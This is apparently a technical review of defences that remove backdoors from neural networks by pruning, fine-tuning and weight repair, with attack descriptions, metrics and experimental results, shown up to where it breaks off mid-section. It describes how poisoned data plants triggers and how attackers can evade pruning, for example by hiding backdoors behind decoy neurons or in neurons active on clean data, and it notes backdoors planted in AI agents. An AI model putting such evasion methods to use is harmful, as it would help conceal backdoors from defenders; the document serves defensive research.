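# Removing Neural Network Backdoors by Pruning, Fine-Tuning, Distillation and Weight-Space Repair

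## Backdoors, clean data and how a repair is scored

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network during training and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the network works as its user expects. Most research on backdoors studies image classification, where the trigger may be a small patch, a faint overlay or a slight distortion of the image. The backdoor usually makes the network assign any image with the trigger to a target class chosen by the attacker, whatever the image shows.

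*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack in a setting where many users download finished networks or pay someone else to train them, because training takes weeks on many processors. These users receive millions of numerical weights and cannot tell what they do by reading them. Some defences try to keep poisoned data out of training, or to detect and reject backdoored models. Repairs change the weights of a finished model. A defender can delete parts of the network (pruning), train it a little more (fine-tuning), make it imitate a cleaner copy of itself (distillation), or combine its weights with those of other models. The repaired network is called a purified model.

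### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

In the best-known example, Gu and colleagues used a detector that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied training photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. Then they trained the network on the clean and altered images together. Training adjusts a network's weights to reproduce the labels it is given, so it pushed this network both to recognise signs and to answer "speed limit" whenever a stop sign carried a yellow square.

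The finished network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this. A careful buyer keeps some labelled images back, runs the delivered network on them and accepts it if it scores high enough. Those images are clean, so none of them contains the trigger. On clean signs, the backdoored detector averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. A second backdoored detector, whose trigger was a picture of a flower, scored 90.2%. The buyer also can't just try out triggers, because the attacker could have chosen any pattern.

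The attacker may not need many altered images. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added 57 images of faces with a particular pair of sunglasses to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000. The trained network then identified more than 90% of faces with those sunglasses as the person the attacker had chosen. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker altered, was about 0.01%. Most tests of repairs use 10%, but a higher rate does not necessarily make the defender's task harder. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *BackdoorBench*, a public benchmark of attacks and defences, that some repairs remove a backdoor more easily when the poisoning rate is high than when it is moderate.

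### What the defender has to work with

The repairs all assume that the defender has the whole model and can inspect, change or retrain any weight. The defender also has a clean set, a small collection of trustworthy labelled examples from the same source as the training data. The defender does not know the trigger or the target class and cannot access the poisoned training data.

In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) gave every repair they compared a clean set equal to 5% of the training data, and that figure has become common. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, that is 2,500 images. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) uses a typical test set-up of seven attacks, a 10% poisoning rate, one target class and 5% clean data.

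The defender can measure how well the model does on clean images but cannot measure whether the backdoor still works, because that requires the trigger, which the defender doesn't have. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) point out in *Fine-Pruning* that their own method disables the backdoor after a certain amount of pruning, but that the defender cannot tell when this happens. Researchers can tell because they planted the backdoor themselves. If they tune a repair's settings by checking when the trigger stops working, the repair will look better in their experiments than it would when used by a real defender.

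The repairs work on a few parts of the network that need names. A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function; the result is its activation. In the usual notation, the activations of layer i are

a_i = φ(w_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

where w_i holds the weights, b_i the constants and φ is the non-linear function. The most common φ turns every negative sum into zero, so a neuron can be silent on one image and active on another. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which many neurons apply the same small grid of weights at different positions in the picture. Together these neurons form a channel. When Liu and colleagues write of pruning a neuron, they mean removing a whole channel, and later work mostly follows them.

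The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels over a set of examples. For each weight, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training, including fine-tuning, moves the weights in small steps against the gradient.

### The attacks that recur in the experiments

Seven attacks appear repeatedly. They differ in what the trigger looks like and in whether the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned images.

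| Attack | Trigger | Labels of poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A small fixed patch, such as a few bright pixels in a corner | Changed to the target class |
| Blended | A second picture mixed faintly into the whole image | Changed to the target class |
| WaNet | A slight, smooth warping of the image | Changed to the target class |
| Input-Aware | A visible pattern that a generator network draws afresh for each image | Changed to the target class |
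| SSBA | An invisible alteration of the whole image, different for each image | Changed to the target class |
| SIG | A faint wave pattern across the whole image | Unchanged |
| Clean-label (LC or CLA) | A visible local pattern on images whose own content the attacker has degraded | Unchanged |

Blended has the simplest formula. The triggered image is α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is an image, k is a trigger picture and α is a blend ratio between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon as k. The attacker can keep α low in the training data, which someone might inspect, and raise it during the attack. The warping in *WaNet* (2021) relies on people being poor at noticing small distortions that a network detects easily. WaNet and Input-Aware require the attacker to run the training, while the other five attacks only require adding images to the training data.

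SIG is also a clean-label attack in the broad sense. In both of the last two rows, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. The network still learns to associate the trigger with that class. The attacker can poison no more images than the target class contains, and the usual 10% rate on CIFAR-10 uses every training image of the class. This is probably why these models are less accurate on clean images even before repair. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports that the SIG and clean-label models initially classified about 84.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92% to 94% for models with other backdoors.

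### How researchers score a repair

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that receive the target label. A good repair lowers the ASR without reducing clean accuracy.

ASR depends on which images are counted. Zhu and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the target class. Otherwise, a flawless model would have an ASR of 10% on CIFAR-10 because it labels the target-class images correctly. *DHBE* (2023) is stricter and counts only images that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added. Small differences in ASR between papers may therefore mean nothing.

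Even a model without a backdoor can have an ASR above zero, because any classifier sometimes mistakes another class for the target. The preprint *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports that models never exposed to a Blended trigger still show an ASR of 2% to 3% on it. Training with ten poisoned images raised that to between 11% and 16%.

A low ASR also doesn't show whether the model now classifies triggered images correctly. Robust accuracy measures this as the share of triggered images that receive their true label. Wu and colleagues note that ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, and that the remainder is the share of triggered images given some other wrong label. They found this remainder smallest on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and largest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. A repair can stop the trigger from producing the attacker's target class and still leave the attacker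 able to cause errors.

To compare repairs with one number, Zhu and colleagues introduced the defence effectiveness rating (DER), and Wu and colleagues adopted the same formula for their benchmark:

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔC-Acc) + 1] / 2

ΔASR is the fall in attack success rate (ASR) and ΔC-Acc is the fall in clean accuracy, both expressed as fractions and measured relative to the backdoored model before repair. The rating is 1 if the repair cuts ASR from 100% to zero without reducing clean accuracy, and 0 if it cuts clean accuracy from 100% to zero and leaves ASR unchanged.

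The average result that Li and colleagues report for their distillation method makes a convenient example. Over six attacks, ASR fell from 99.04% to 7.22% and clean accuracy from 83.50% to 80.83%. The falls are 0.9182 and 0.0267, so

DER = (0.9182 − 0.0267 + 1) / 2 = 0.946

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and 9,000 of them are outside any given target class. If the average applied to all 9,000, the trigger would have worked on about 8,914 images before the repair and would still work on about 650 after it. These counts are only illustrative, because one of the six attacks ran on a different dataset of traffic signs. Results also varied widely between attacks. The remaining ASR was 2.52% for SIG, or about 227 of 9,000 images, and 19.63% for an attack called Trojan, or nearly 1,770. The repair also caused about 267 additional mistakes per 10,000 ordinary images.

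DER has three weaknesses that affect how to read the results. The first is its scale. A repair that changes nothing scores 0.5, so a score of 0.55 is close to complete failure, though it looks middling. The tables of Zhu and colleagues contain several entries of 0.5.

A second problem is that DER treats one point of ASR as equal to one point of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested two defences against a backdoor called LF, whose trigger lies in the low frequencies of the image. Fine-pruning kept clean accuracy at 92.05% and left an ASR of 21.32%. ABL, which retrains from the poisoned data and so has more information to use, cut ASR to 0.86% and clean accuracy to 71.68%. Both defences receive a DER of 0.884, but few users would consider a model in which the trigger still works on a fifth of images equivalent to one that has lost 21 points of accuracy. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional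 Attribution* (2026) still compares defences by DER, and it does so at whichever operating point gives its own method the highest rating, a choice that a defender without the trigger could not make.

The third weakness is the max around the accuracy term, which counts every gain in accuracy as zero. Zhu and colleagues added it because they considered gains rare, but gains are not rare when the backdoored model was poor to begin with. In their own results, plain fine-tuning raised the clean-label model's accuracy from 84.55% to 90.38%.

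Xu and colleagues found another source of such gains in a configuration file. BackdoorBench trains most of its models for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and reduces the step size during training. For WaNet, Input-Aware and a third attack, the file schedules the first reduction at epoch 100, when training is already over. These models therefore don't fully converge, and fine-tuning completes their training. To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and ran three repairs on models trained with at most ten poisoned images. For WaNet, the repairs raised clean accuracy by an average of 1.84 points under its original schedule but lowered it by 0.78 under the BadNets schedule. For BadNets, they lowered it by 0.50 points under its original schedule but raised it by 2.08 under the WaNet schedule.

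Their remedy is to apply the same repair to a second model, identical except for the poison, and to report its accuracy loss alongside the usual figure. On BadNets, the backdoored model lost 2.10 points after fine-tuning, while the clean one lost only 0.13. Xu and colleagues do not attribute the difference to removing the backdoor, because the two models started from different accuracies. The evidence comes from CIFAR images and a few network designs. It does not affect rankings of repairs against a single attack, because those repairs all start from the same model, but it is a good reason to distrust any claim that a repair preserves or improves accuracy.

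The most serious limitation is that ASR measures only whether one particular trigger works. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this on unrepaired models. On CIFAR-10, a BadNets model that had learned its patch in the top-left corner also responded to the patch in the top-right corner, but not in either bottom corner. Testing only the bottom corners would have given a low ASR even though the backdoor was fully working. With Blended and SIG, a stronger version of the trigger often succeeded where a weaker one failed.

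So an ASR of 7.22% means that the original trigger, as the evaluator applied it, now fails on about 93 images in 100. The backdoor may still be in the weights, and some purified models regain a high ASR after slight retraining or a change to the trigger.

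## Pruning neurons that stay dormant on clean data

A backdoored network performs its ordinary task almost as well as a clean network with the same number of neurons, even though it also implements the backdoor. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that networks have spare capacity, and hypothesized that training puts the backdoor into neurons that the ordinary task doesn't use. If so, a defender could remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger by running clean images through the network and deleting the neurons that hardly respond.

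The hypothesis comes from an observation by Gu and colleagues. They averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored traffic-sign detector, separately for clean and triggered images. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, while the rest responded the same way to both kinds of image. Gu and colleagues then multiplied the weights leading into the three groups to strengthen the attack, and adapted the detector to Swedish signs. Multiplying the weights by 20 lowered the adapted detector's accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, which is good evidence that these neurons carried the backdoor. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, so the neurons were probably not completely inactive on clean images.

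The separation appeared only in the later layers of the sign detector. In a simpler network that reads handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that seemed to recognise the trigger, but the sign detector had none. They suggest that because signs appear at many sizes and angles, the detector comes to recognise the trigger gradually, over several layers. Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer, reasoning that later layers encode features sparsely, so removing neurons there has a larger effect on the network's behaviour.

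### The procedure and its three phases

The defender runs the clean set through the network and records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes channels one at a time, from the lowest average up, measuring clean accuracy after each removal and stopping once it has fallen past a chosen limit. The method takes little compute because it requires no training.

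Liu and colleagues observed that pruning passes through roughly three phases. The table illustrates them with invented numbers for an eight-channel layer in a network that starts with 95% clean accuracy and 99% ASR.

| Channel (invented example) | Average activation on clean images | Average activation on triggered images | Clean accuracy after removal | ASR after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 95% | 99% |
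| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 95% | 99% |
| C | 0.02 | 2.40 | 95% | 46% |
| D | 0.03 | 1.90 | 95% | 1% |
| E | 0.45 | 0.44 | 93% | 1% |
| F | 0.80 | 0.82 | 86% | 1% |
| G | 1.10 | 1.05 | Not reached | Not reached |
| H | 1.60 | 1.62 | Not reached | Not reached |

Channels A and B respond to almost nothing, so removing them has no effect. Channels C and D respond strongly to the trigger and hardly at all to clean images, so removing them destroys the backdoor without reducing accuracy. From E onward, the defender removes channels that the network needs for its ordinary task. A defender who will accept an accuracy loss of at most 4 points stops at F, where the loss reaches 9.

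The defender sees only the two columns about clean images, which hardly change between B and D. The defender therefore has to keep pruning until accuracy drops, assuming that pruning will remove the backdoor before then.

### What pruning did to three backdoors

Liu and colleagues tried this on three networks. The first recognised the faces of 1,283 people and carried the sunglasses backdoor of Chen and colleagues. The second recognised spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it output the next digit up. The third detected traffic signs, and a Post-it note made it misclassify them, with no particular target class.

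Pruning stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4 points. By then, ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. In each case, the sharp fall came only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned. For the last convolutional layer of the speech network, which has 256 channels, this range would correspond to roughly 174 to 210 channels. Clean accuracy stayed close to its original level at least until the sharp fall in ASR, so these layers had a lot of spare capacity.

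The traffic-sign figure is measured differently from the other two. Because any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, Liu and colleagues define ASR here as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs. A sticker on a sign can also confuse a detector with no backdoor. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, such a detector scored 90.0% on clean signs and 82.0% on signs with a yellow square, an ASR of about 9% by this definition. Some of the remaining 35% may come from this confusion, though probably not most of it.

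### An attack that hides behind decoys

The procedure works only if the backdoor's neurons are dormant on clean images. An attacker who knows this can use what Liu and colleagues call the pruning-aware attack, which identifies the neurons the ordinary task needs and trains the backdoor into those. The remaining neurons stay in the network as decoys, dormant on both clean and triggered images. A defender who prunes the least active neurons first removes these decoys before reaching the neurons that carry the backdoor.

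In the invented table, this would move the backdoor function of C and D to G and H. Those channels would respond to clean images as before, but more strongly or differently to triggered ones. The defender would reach the accuracy limit at F while the backdoor was still intact.

The real networks behaved similarly. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both kinds of image. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, the attack confined all activity to 3–15% of the neurons. Clean accuracy before pruning was the same as with the ordinary attack.

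Pruning then failed on all three networks. In the face network, clean accuracy had already dropped below 23% by the time ASR fell. In the speech network, reducing ASR to 13% lowered accuracy by 55 points, compared with 4 points previously. In the traffic-sign network, accuracy fell while ASR stayed high.

Liu and colleagues observe more generally that a network can encode a trigger in how strongly neurons respond as well as in which neurons respond, because the usual activation function can output any value from zero upward. A trigger could also work by silencing neurons that clean images activate. Averaging activations over clean images reveals neither mechanism. The attack requires control of the training process, so someone who can only add altered images to a dataset could not carry it out.

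### Why fine-tuning alone leaves dormant neurons unchanged

Liu and colleagues argue that training the network a little more on the clean set, the obvious alternative to pruning, cannot remove a backdoor in dormant neurons because of how gradients work.

Take a neuron with weighted sum z and activation a = φ(z). Let w be a weight leading into it from an earlier neuron with activation x, and let v be a weight leading out of it into a later neuron with weighted sum s. For one image, the gradients of the loss L are

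∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · φ′(z) · x

∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂s) · a

where φ′ is the slope of φ. With the usual φ, an image that makes z negative gives φ′(z) = 0 and a = 0, so both gradients are zero. If z is negative on every image in the clean set, the gradients are zero on all of them and fine-tuning leaves w and v as they were. The clean images have no bearing on these weights, because the network's answers on clean images do not depend on them.

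Liu and colleagues prune first and then fine-tune, a combination they call fine-pruning. Against an ordinary backdoor, pruning removes the neurons that carry it, which are dormant on clean images, and fine-tuning recovers the lost accuracy. The pruning-aware attack places the backdoor in neurons that clean images activate, so pruning removes only decoys, but fine-tuning can change the weights of the neurons that carry the backdoor.

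The paper compares fine-tuning with fine-pruning on both kinds of attack. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Network and attack | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4% / 99.8% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.7% / 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8% / 78.0% | 98.8% / 52.0% | 98.6% / 0% |
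| Traffic signs, ordinary | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 82.0% / 89.9% | 87.2% / 41.9% | 87.4% / 36.6% |

Fine-pruning succeeded most clearly against the ordinary speech backdoor. Fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 43.5%, while pruning first reduced it to 2% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The ordinary traffic-sign backdoor also supports the argument, since fine-tuning alone barely reduced its ASR. But fine-pruning still left that detector with an ASR of 28.8%, and 36.6% after the pruning-aware attack, so an attacker could still cause many errors.

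Other rows fit this explanation less well. Fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary face backdoor completely, although it should have left dormant neurons unchanged. The gradient argument strictly applies only to neurons that never activate on clean images, and a neuron with a low average activation may still respond to a few of them. Fine-tuning also changes the layers before and after a dormant neuron, so even though the neuron keeps its weights, a triggered image may no longer activate it, or its activation may no longer lead to the target class.

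The speech network shows the opposite anomaly. Fine-tuning should have worked better against the pruning-aware attack than against the ordinary backdoor, because the pruning-aware attack placed its backdoor in neurons that clean inputs activate. It worked worse, leaving an attack success rate of 52%. Pruning before fine-tuning reduced the rate to zero, although pruning was supposed to remove only decoy neurons. Perhaps it also removed some of the neurons that the backdoor shared with the clean task.

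A gap in the argument may explain part of this. A nonzero gradient means that fine-tuning can move a weight, but not necessarily away from the backdoor. If the network already classifies clean images well, there is little pressure for the weights to move at all. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could defeat fine-pruning by delivering weights close to a minimum of the clean loss at which the backdoor still works. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase the backdoor, because fine-tuning would then amount to training from scratch, but they don't say how much a defender needs.

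They also treat the choice of repair as a game in which the defender's score is clean accuracy minus ASR. For speech, fine-tuning scores 0.555 against the ordinary attack and 0.468 against the pruning-aware one, while fine-pruning scores 0.968 and 0.986. Fine-pruning is therefore the defender's better choice against either attack. It added little computing time, since their networks finished fine-tuning within minutes on powerful processors, whereas training a large network from scratch could take days.

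### Backdoors that share neurons with the ordinary task

All three of the ordinary backdoors that Liu and colleagues tested used a fixed trigger. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, instead gave each image its own trigger and trained the classifier to ignore triggers made for other images. On CIFAR-10, the model assigned 99.3% of images with their own triggers to the target class and correctly classified 88.2% of images with another image's trigger. The network therefore has to check whether the trigger matches the image, which a detector for one fixed pattern cannot do.

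Nguyen and Tran pruned neurons from these models in order of their activation on clean data, using handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). Clean accuracy was never substantially higher than ASR on any of the three datasets. Any amount of pruning that lowered ASR also lowered clean accuracy about as much.

In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) let the attacker choose the target class separately for each image. Their generator takes an image and a target class and produces a faint trigger for that pair. On CIFAR-10, they tried every wrong class as the target for each test image, and the attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time while lowering clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. When they pruned dormant neurons, the attack success rate fell considerably less than clean accuracy at every pruning ratio, on every dataset they tried.

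Both results are evidence against the idea that backdoors generally sit in separable, dormant neurons. The evidence is indirect because neither paper maps which neurons its backdoor uses. Both results also cover only pruning, without the fine-tuning that completes the repair.

*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence by plotting average activations in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored network for clean and triggered images. To some extent, the neurons with high activations on triggered images also had high activations on clean ones, though lower than with the trigger. Lin and colleagues infer that the clean and backdoor tasks both depend on clean and triggered activations acting together in the same neurons. Liu and colleagues had earlier raised the possibility that a network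 could store a backdoor this way, in how strongly its neurons respond, and here it did so even though the attacker was not trying to evade pruning.

Clean-label attacks may produce the same overlap. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) plants such backdoors in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Pruning the least active neurons until accuracy fell by 4 points left ASR unchanged in three of the combinations of network and dataset. ASR fell by at most 28 points in the others, and the paper attributes the larger falls to chance because they varied so much between training runs. The paper's explanation is that the poisoned images keep their true labels, so the network learns the trigger with neurons that it already uses for that class.

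A similar argument applies to attacks with several target classes. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) points out that when the target depends on the image's true class, the network must first recognise the image much as it would a clean one. The backdoor therefore relies less on a separate set of neurons.

An attacker who edits the weights directly can place the backdoor in neurons that are active on clean data. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) does this in vision transformers. Its main backdoor neuron in the first block ranks 1,535th out of 1,536 from least to most active on clean data, so a defender pruning in that order would have to remove nearly the whole layer to reach it. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also avoids filters with low clean activations. Its backdoors kept an ASR of between 81% and 96% after fine-pruning that lowered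 accuracy by 5 points.

The comparison models in that experiment fit the hypothesis less well. They carried ordinary backdoors planted with poisoned data, which should have been easy to prune. On CIFAR-10, they kept an ASR of 93% to 98% at the same loss of accuracy, higher than that of the handcrafted backdoors. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they kept 69% and 80%.

### How complete fine-pruning fared later

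Fine-pruning can work on a backdoor even when the hypothesis is wrong about it. Input-Aware is the best example. Nguyen and Tran had found that pruning could not separate this backdoor from the ordinary task, yet on CIFAR-10 with 5% clean data, Zhu and colleagues measured an ASR of 65.85% after fine-tuning alone and 10.95% after fine-pruning. Pruning may damage the shared neurons enough that fine-tuning rebuilds them for clean images only, but none of these experiments tested that.

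Song, Song and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*. Fine-pruning reduced Input-Aware's attack success rate (ASR) to 7.37% on CIFAR-10, 8.35% on CIFAR-100 and 0.39% on GTSRB, while fine-tuning alone never brought it to 10% or below on any of the three. However, Song and colleagues tried several amounts of pruning and kept the most accurate model among those with an ASR of at most 10%. A defender without the trigger would have to choose the amount of pruning without knowing the ASR. Overall clean accuracy rose by between 1.75 and 5.17 points on the three datasets, so the backdoored models may not have finished training. On GTSRB, accuracy rose by 1.75 points overall but fell by 14.44 points in the worst-affected class.

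Pruning before fine-tuning can also give worse results than fine-tuning alone. On Tiny ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone cut the ASR of Input-Aware to 0.68% and left clean accuracy at 57.86%. Fine-pruning left an ASR of 3.75% and lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. *SoK* (2023), a comparison of trigger types, reports that the ASR of WaNet and SSBA fell dramatically even when no neurons were pruned. Fine-tuning alone caused that fall, but a table that listed only the fine-pruning result would make pruning appear responsible.

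Results for fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, vary widely. Zhu and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.84% after fine-pruning a BadNets model on CIFAR-10, while Li and colleagues reported an average ASR of about 67% in a comparison published in 2021. The experiments used different networks, attacks and stopping rules, and the original tests of fine-pruning covered only convolutional networks with one activation function.

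*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) returns to dormant neurons in newer systems, rewriting them to plant backdoors in AI agents, which are language models that take actions. The paper acknowledges that such neurons are natural candidates for pruning, but does not establish whether a given pruning rule would remove the backdoor.

On image classifiers, *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) ranks fine-pruning last among the pruning-based defences it compares. The paper describes this result as expected, because fine-pruning selects neurons the way engineers do to shrink a network and has no criterion designed to find backdoors.

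## Pruning neurons by their sensitivity

Low activation on clean images is a poor sign of a backdoor when the backdoor uses neurons that the ordinary task also needs. Later pruning methods instead look for neurons that turn a small change into a large effect. A backdoored network must contain some of these neurons, because a trigger usually changes the image only slightly but completely changes the network's answer.

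A defender without the trigger can still search for such neurons. One method alters the neurons' weights and checks how the network's outputs change. Another calculates from the weights how strongly each channel could amplify any change to the image. A third retrains the network to fail on clean images and records which weights change.

### Perturbing neurons until the backdoor appears

Wu and Wang (2021) found in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* that perturbing a backdoored network's neurons can produce backdoor behaviour without a trigger. They compared a clean ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10 with two backdoored ones, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an Input-Aware backdoor. For each neuron, they multiplied the incoming weights by 1 + δ and the bias by 1 + ξ, choosing δ and ξ between −ε and ε to maximise the loss on clean images. For the same ε, the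 backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one, and they misclassified most of these images as the target class.

As an invented example, suppose a backdoor neuron's weighted inputs add up to 0.9 on a clean image and its constant is −1.0. The sum is −0.1, so the neuron is inactive. With ε = 0.4, the defender can multiply the weights by 1.4 and the constant by 0.6, which gives 1.26 − 0.60 = 0.66. The neuron now activates as if the trigger were present and pushes the output towards the target class. If the weighted inputs and the constant were both negative, no scaling of this size could activate the neuron directly, though changes to earlier neurons might.

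Adversarial Neuron Pruning uses this sensitivity to choose what to remove. Each neuron gets a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, so a mask of 1 leaves the neuron alone and a mask of 0 prunes it. The defender looks for the masks that solve

min over m of [ α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

Here L is the loss on the clean set, w and b are the network's weights and constants, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights or constant by that neuron's factor. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst perturbation within the limit ε.

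If the mask of the example neuron falls to 0, its weights can be multiplied by at most 0.4. The worst perturbation then gives 0.36 − 0.60 = −0.24, and the neuron stays inactive. The first term does not rise, because the neuron contributed nothing on clean images. Lowering the mask of a neuron that the ordinary task needs would raise the first term, so that neuron's mask tends to stay high.

All masks start at 1. For each batch of clean images, the defender draws random perturbations, takes one gradient step to make them more harmful, and then adjusts the masks to lower the combined loss. After 2,000 rounds, the defender prunes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged, without fine-tuning. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so a few hundred images are enough to learn the masks.

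Most modern image networks use batch normalisation, which brings each channel's values to a standard range and then applies a learned scale and shift. The normalisation would cancel the effect of multiplying the weights, so the defender perturbs and masks the scale and shift instead.

Wu and Wang tested the method on six CIFAR-10 backdoors with 500 clean images, 1% of the training set. The average ASR fell from 97.6% to 1.2%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.47 points. Fine-pruning with the same images left an average ASR of 21.3%. Plain fine-tuning with a large step size reduced it to 3.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 7.04 points.

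The method depends mainly on the perturbation. When the researchers set α to 1, which removes the second term, no mask came close to zero and ASR stayed high throughout. They also found that the results depend on which layers the defender prunes. In a small network for handwritten digits, removing two neurons from the second layer cut ASR to 0.43% and left accuracy at 99.04%. Removing 150 neurons from a later, fully connected layer left ASR at 4.42% and accuracy at 92.48%.

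Using more gradient steps to search for harmful perturbations can help or hurt, depending on ε. Against Blended, with ε = 0.1, one step per round left an ASR of 65.19% and ten steps left 0.90%. With ε = 0.4, one step left 0.46% and ten steps left 31.34%. Wu and Wang attribute this to large perturbations making so many neurons sensitive that the backdoor neurons no longer stand out. The ten-step version at ε = 0.4 also had the higher clean accuracy, 94.28% against 93.44%, so a defender choosing by clean accuracy would have picked the setting with the higher ASR.

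Wu and Wang suggest that a defender can choose α by planting a known backdoor such as BadNets, tuning α against it, and reusing that value on the suspect model. Any α from 0.1 to 0.6 worked well against BadNets. The right ε depends on the network. MobileNet-V2, a smaller design, needed ε = 0.2 because the search failed to converge at 0.4.

### Bounding how strongly a channel can amplify a change

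Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, dispense with the clean set. They rely on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can multiply the distance between two inputs. A function g has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′

Calculating the exact constant of a deep network is hard, but an upper bound follows from the weights. Let W₁, W₂ and so on be the weights of successive layers, and let σ(W) be the most that a layer can stretch any input. The usual activation function never increases the distance between two values. For channel k of layer l, with weights w_k, the constant therefore satisfies

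K_k ≤ ‖w_k‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_(l−1))

Suppose the earlier layers can at most double the size of a change. A channel whose weights have norm 1.0 has a bound of 2, and one with norm 3.0 has a bound of 6. If a trigger moves the image by a distance of 0.5, it can shift the first channel's output by at most 1 and the second's by at most 3. The factor of 2 is the same for every channel in the layer, so the defender needs to compare only the norms. For convolutional layers, Zheng and colleagues use an approximation that takes less computation, and they merge batch normalisation into the layer before it.

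The defender computes the mean μ and standard deviation s of these norms within a layer and prunes every channel whose norm is above μ + u · s. Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and u = 5 on Tiny ImageNet. The table shows the results of using u = 3 on two invented layers of 16 channels. In both layers, the ordinary channels are split equally among norms of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2.

| Invented layer | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Channels pruned |
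|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ordinary channels, one with norm 3.0 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 2.65 | The one with norm 3.0 |
| 12 ordinary channels, four with norm 3.0 | 1.50 | 0.88 | 4.13 | None |

In the second layer, the four large channels raise the mean and the standard deviation so much that none of them counts as an outlier. The rule limits how many channels can be pruned, because in any set of numbers, at most a fraction 1/(1 + u²) can lie u or more standard deviations above the mean. The defender can therefore prune at most a tenth of a layer with u = 3, and at most one channel in 26 with u = 5.

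On seven CIFAR-10 backdoors, channel-Lipschitz pruning cut the average ASR from 98.72% to 2.81%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.67 points. On Tiny ImageNet, it cut ASR from 97.47% to 1.89%, and accuracy fell by 1.04 points. Pruning took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary CPU. The best u depended on the network. Values between 3 and 4 worked well for most, but VGG-16 did best at about 9, which worked for none of the others. A defender with no clean images could not measure accuracy, so they would have little way to notice a bad choice of u.

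### Checking the choice of neurons with the trigger

Zheng and colleagues also needed to know whether channels with high bounds were the ones that responded to the trigger. For this they defined the trigger-activated change of a channel:

TAC_k = average over test images x of ‖F_k(x) − F_k(t(x))‖

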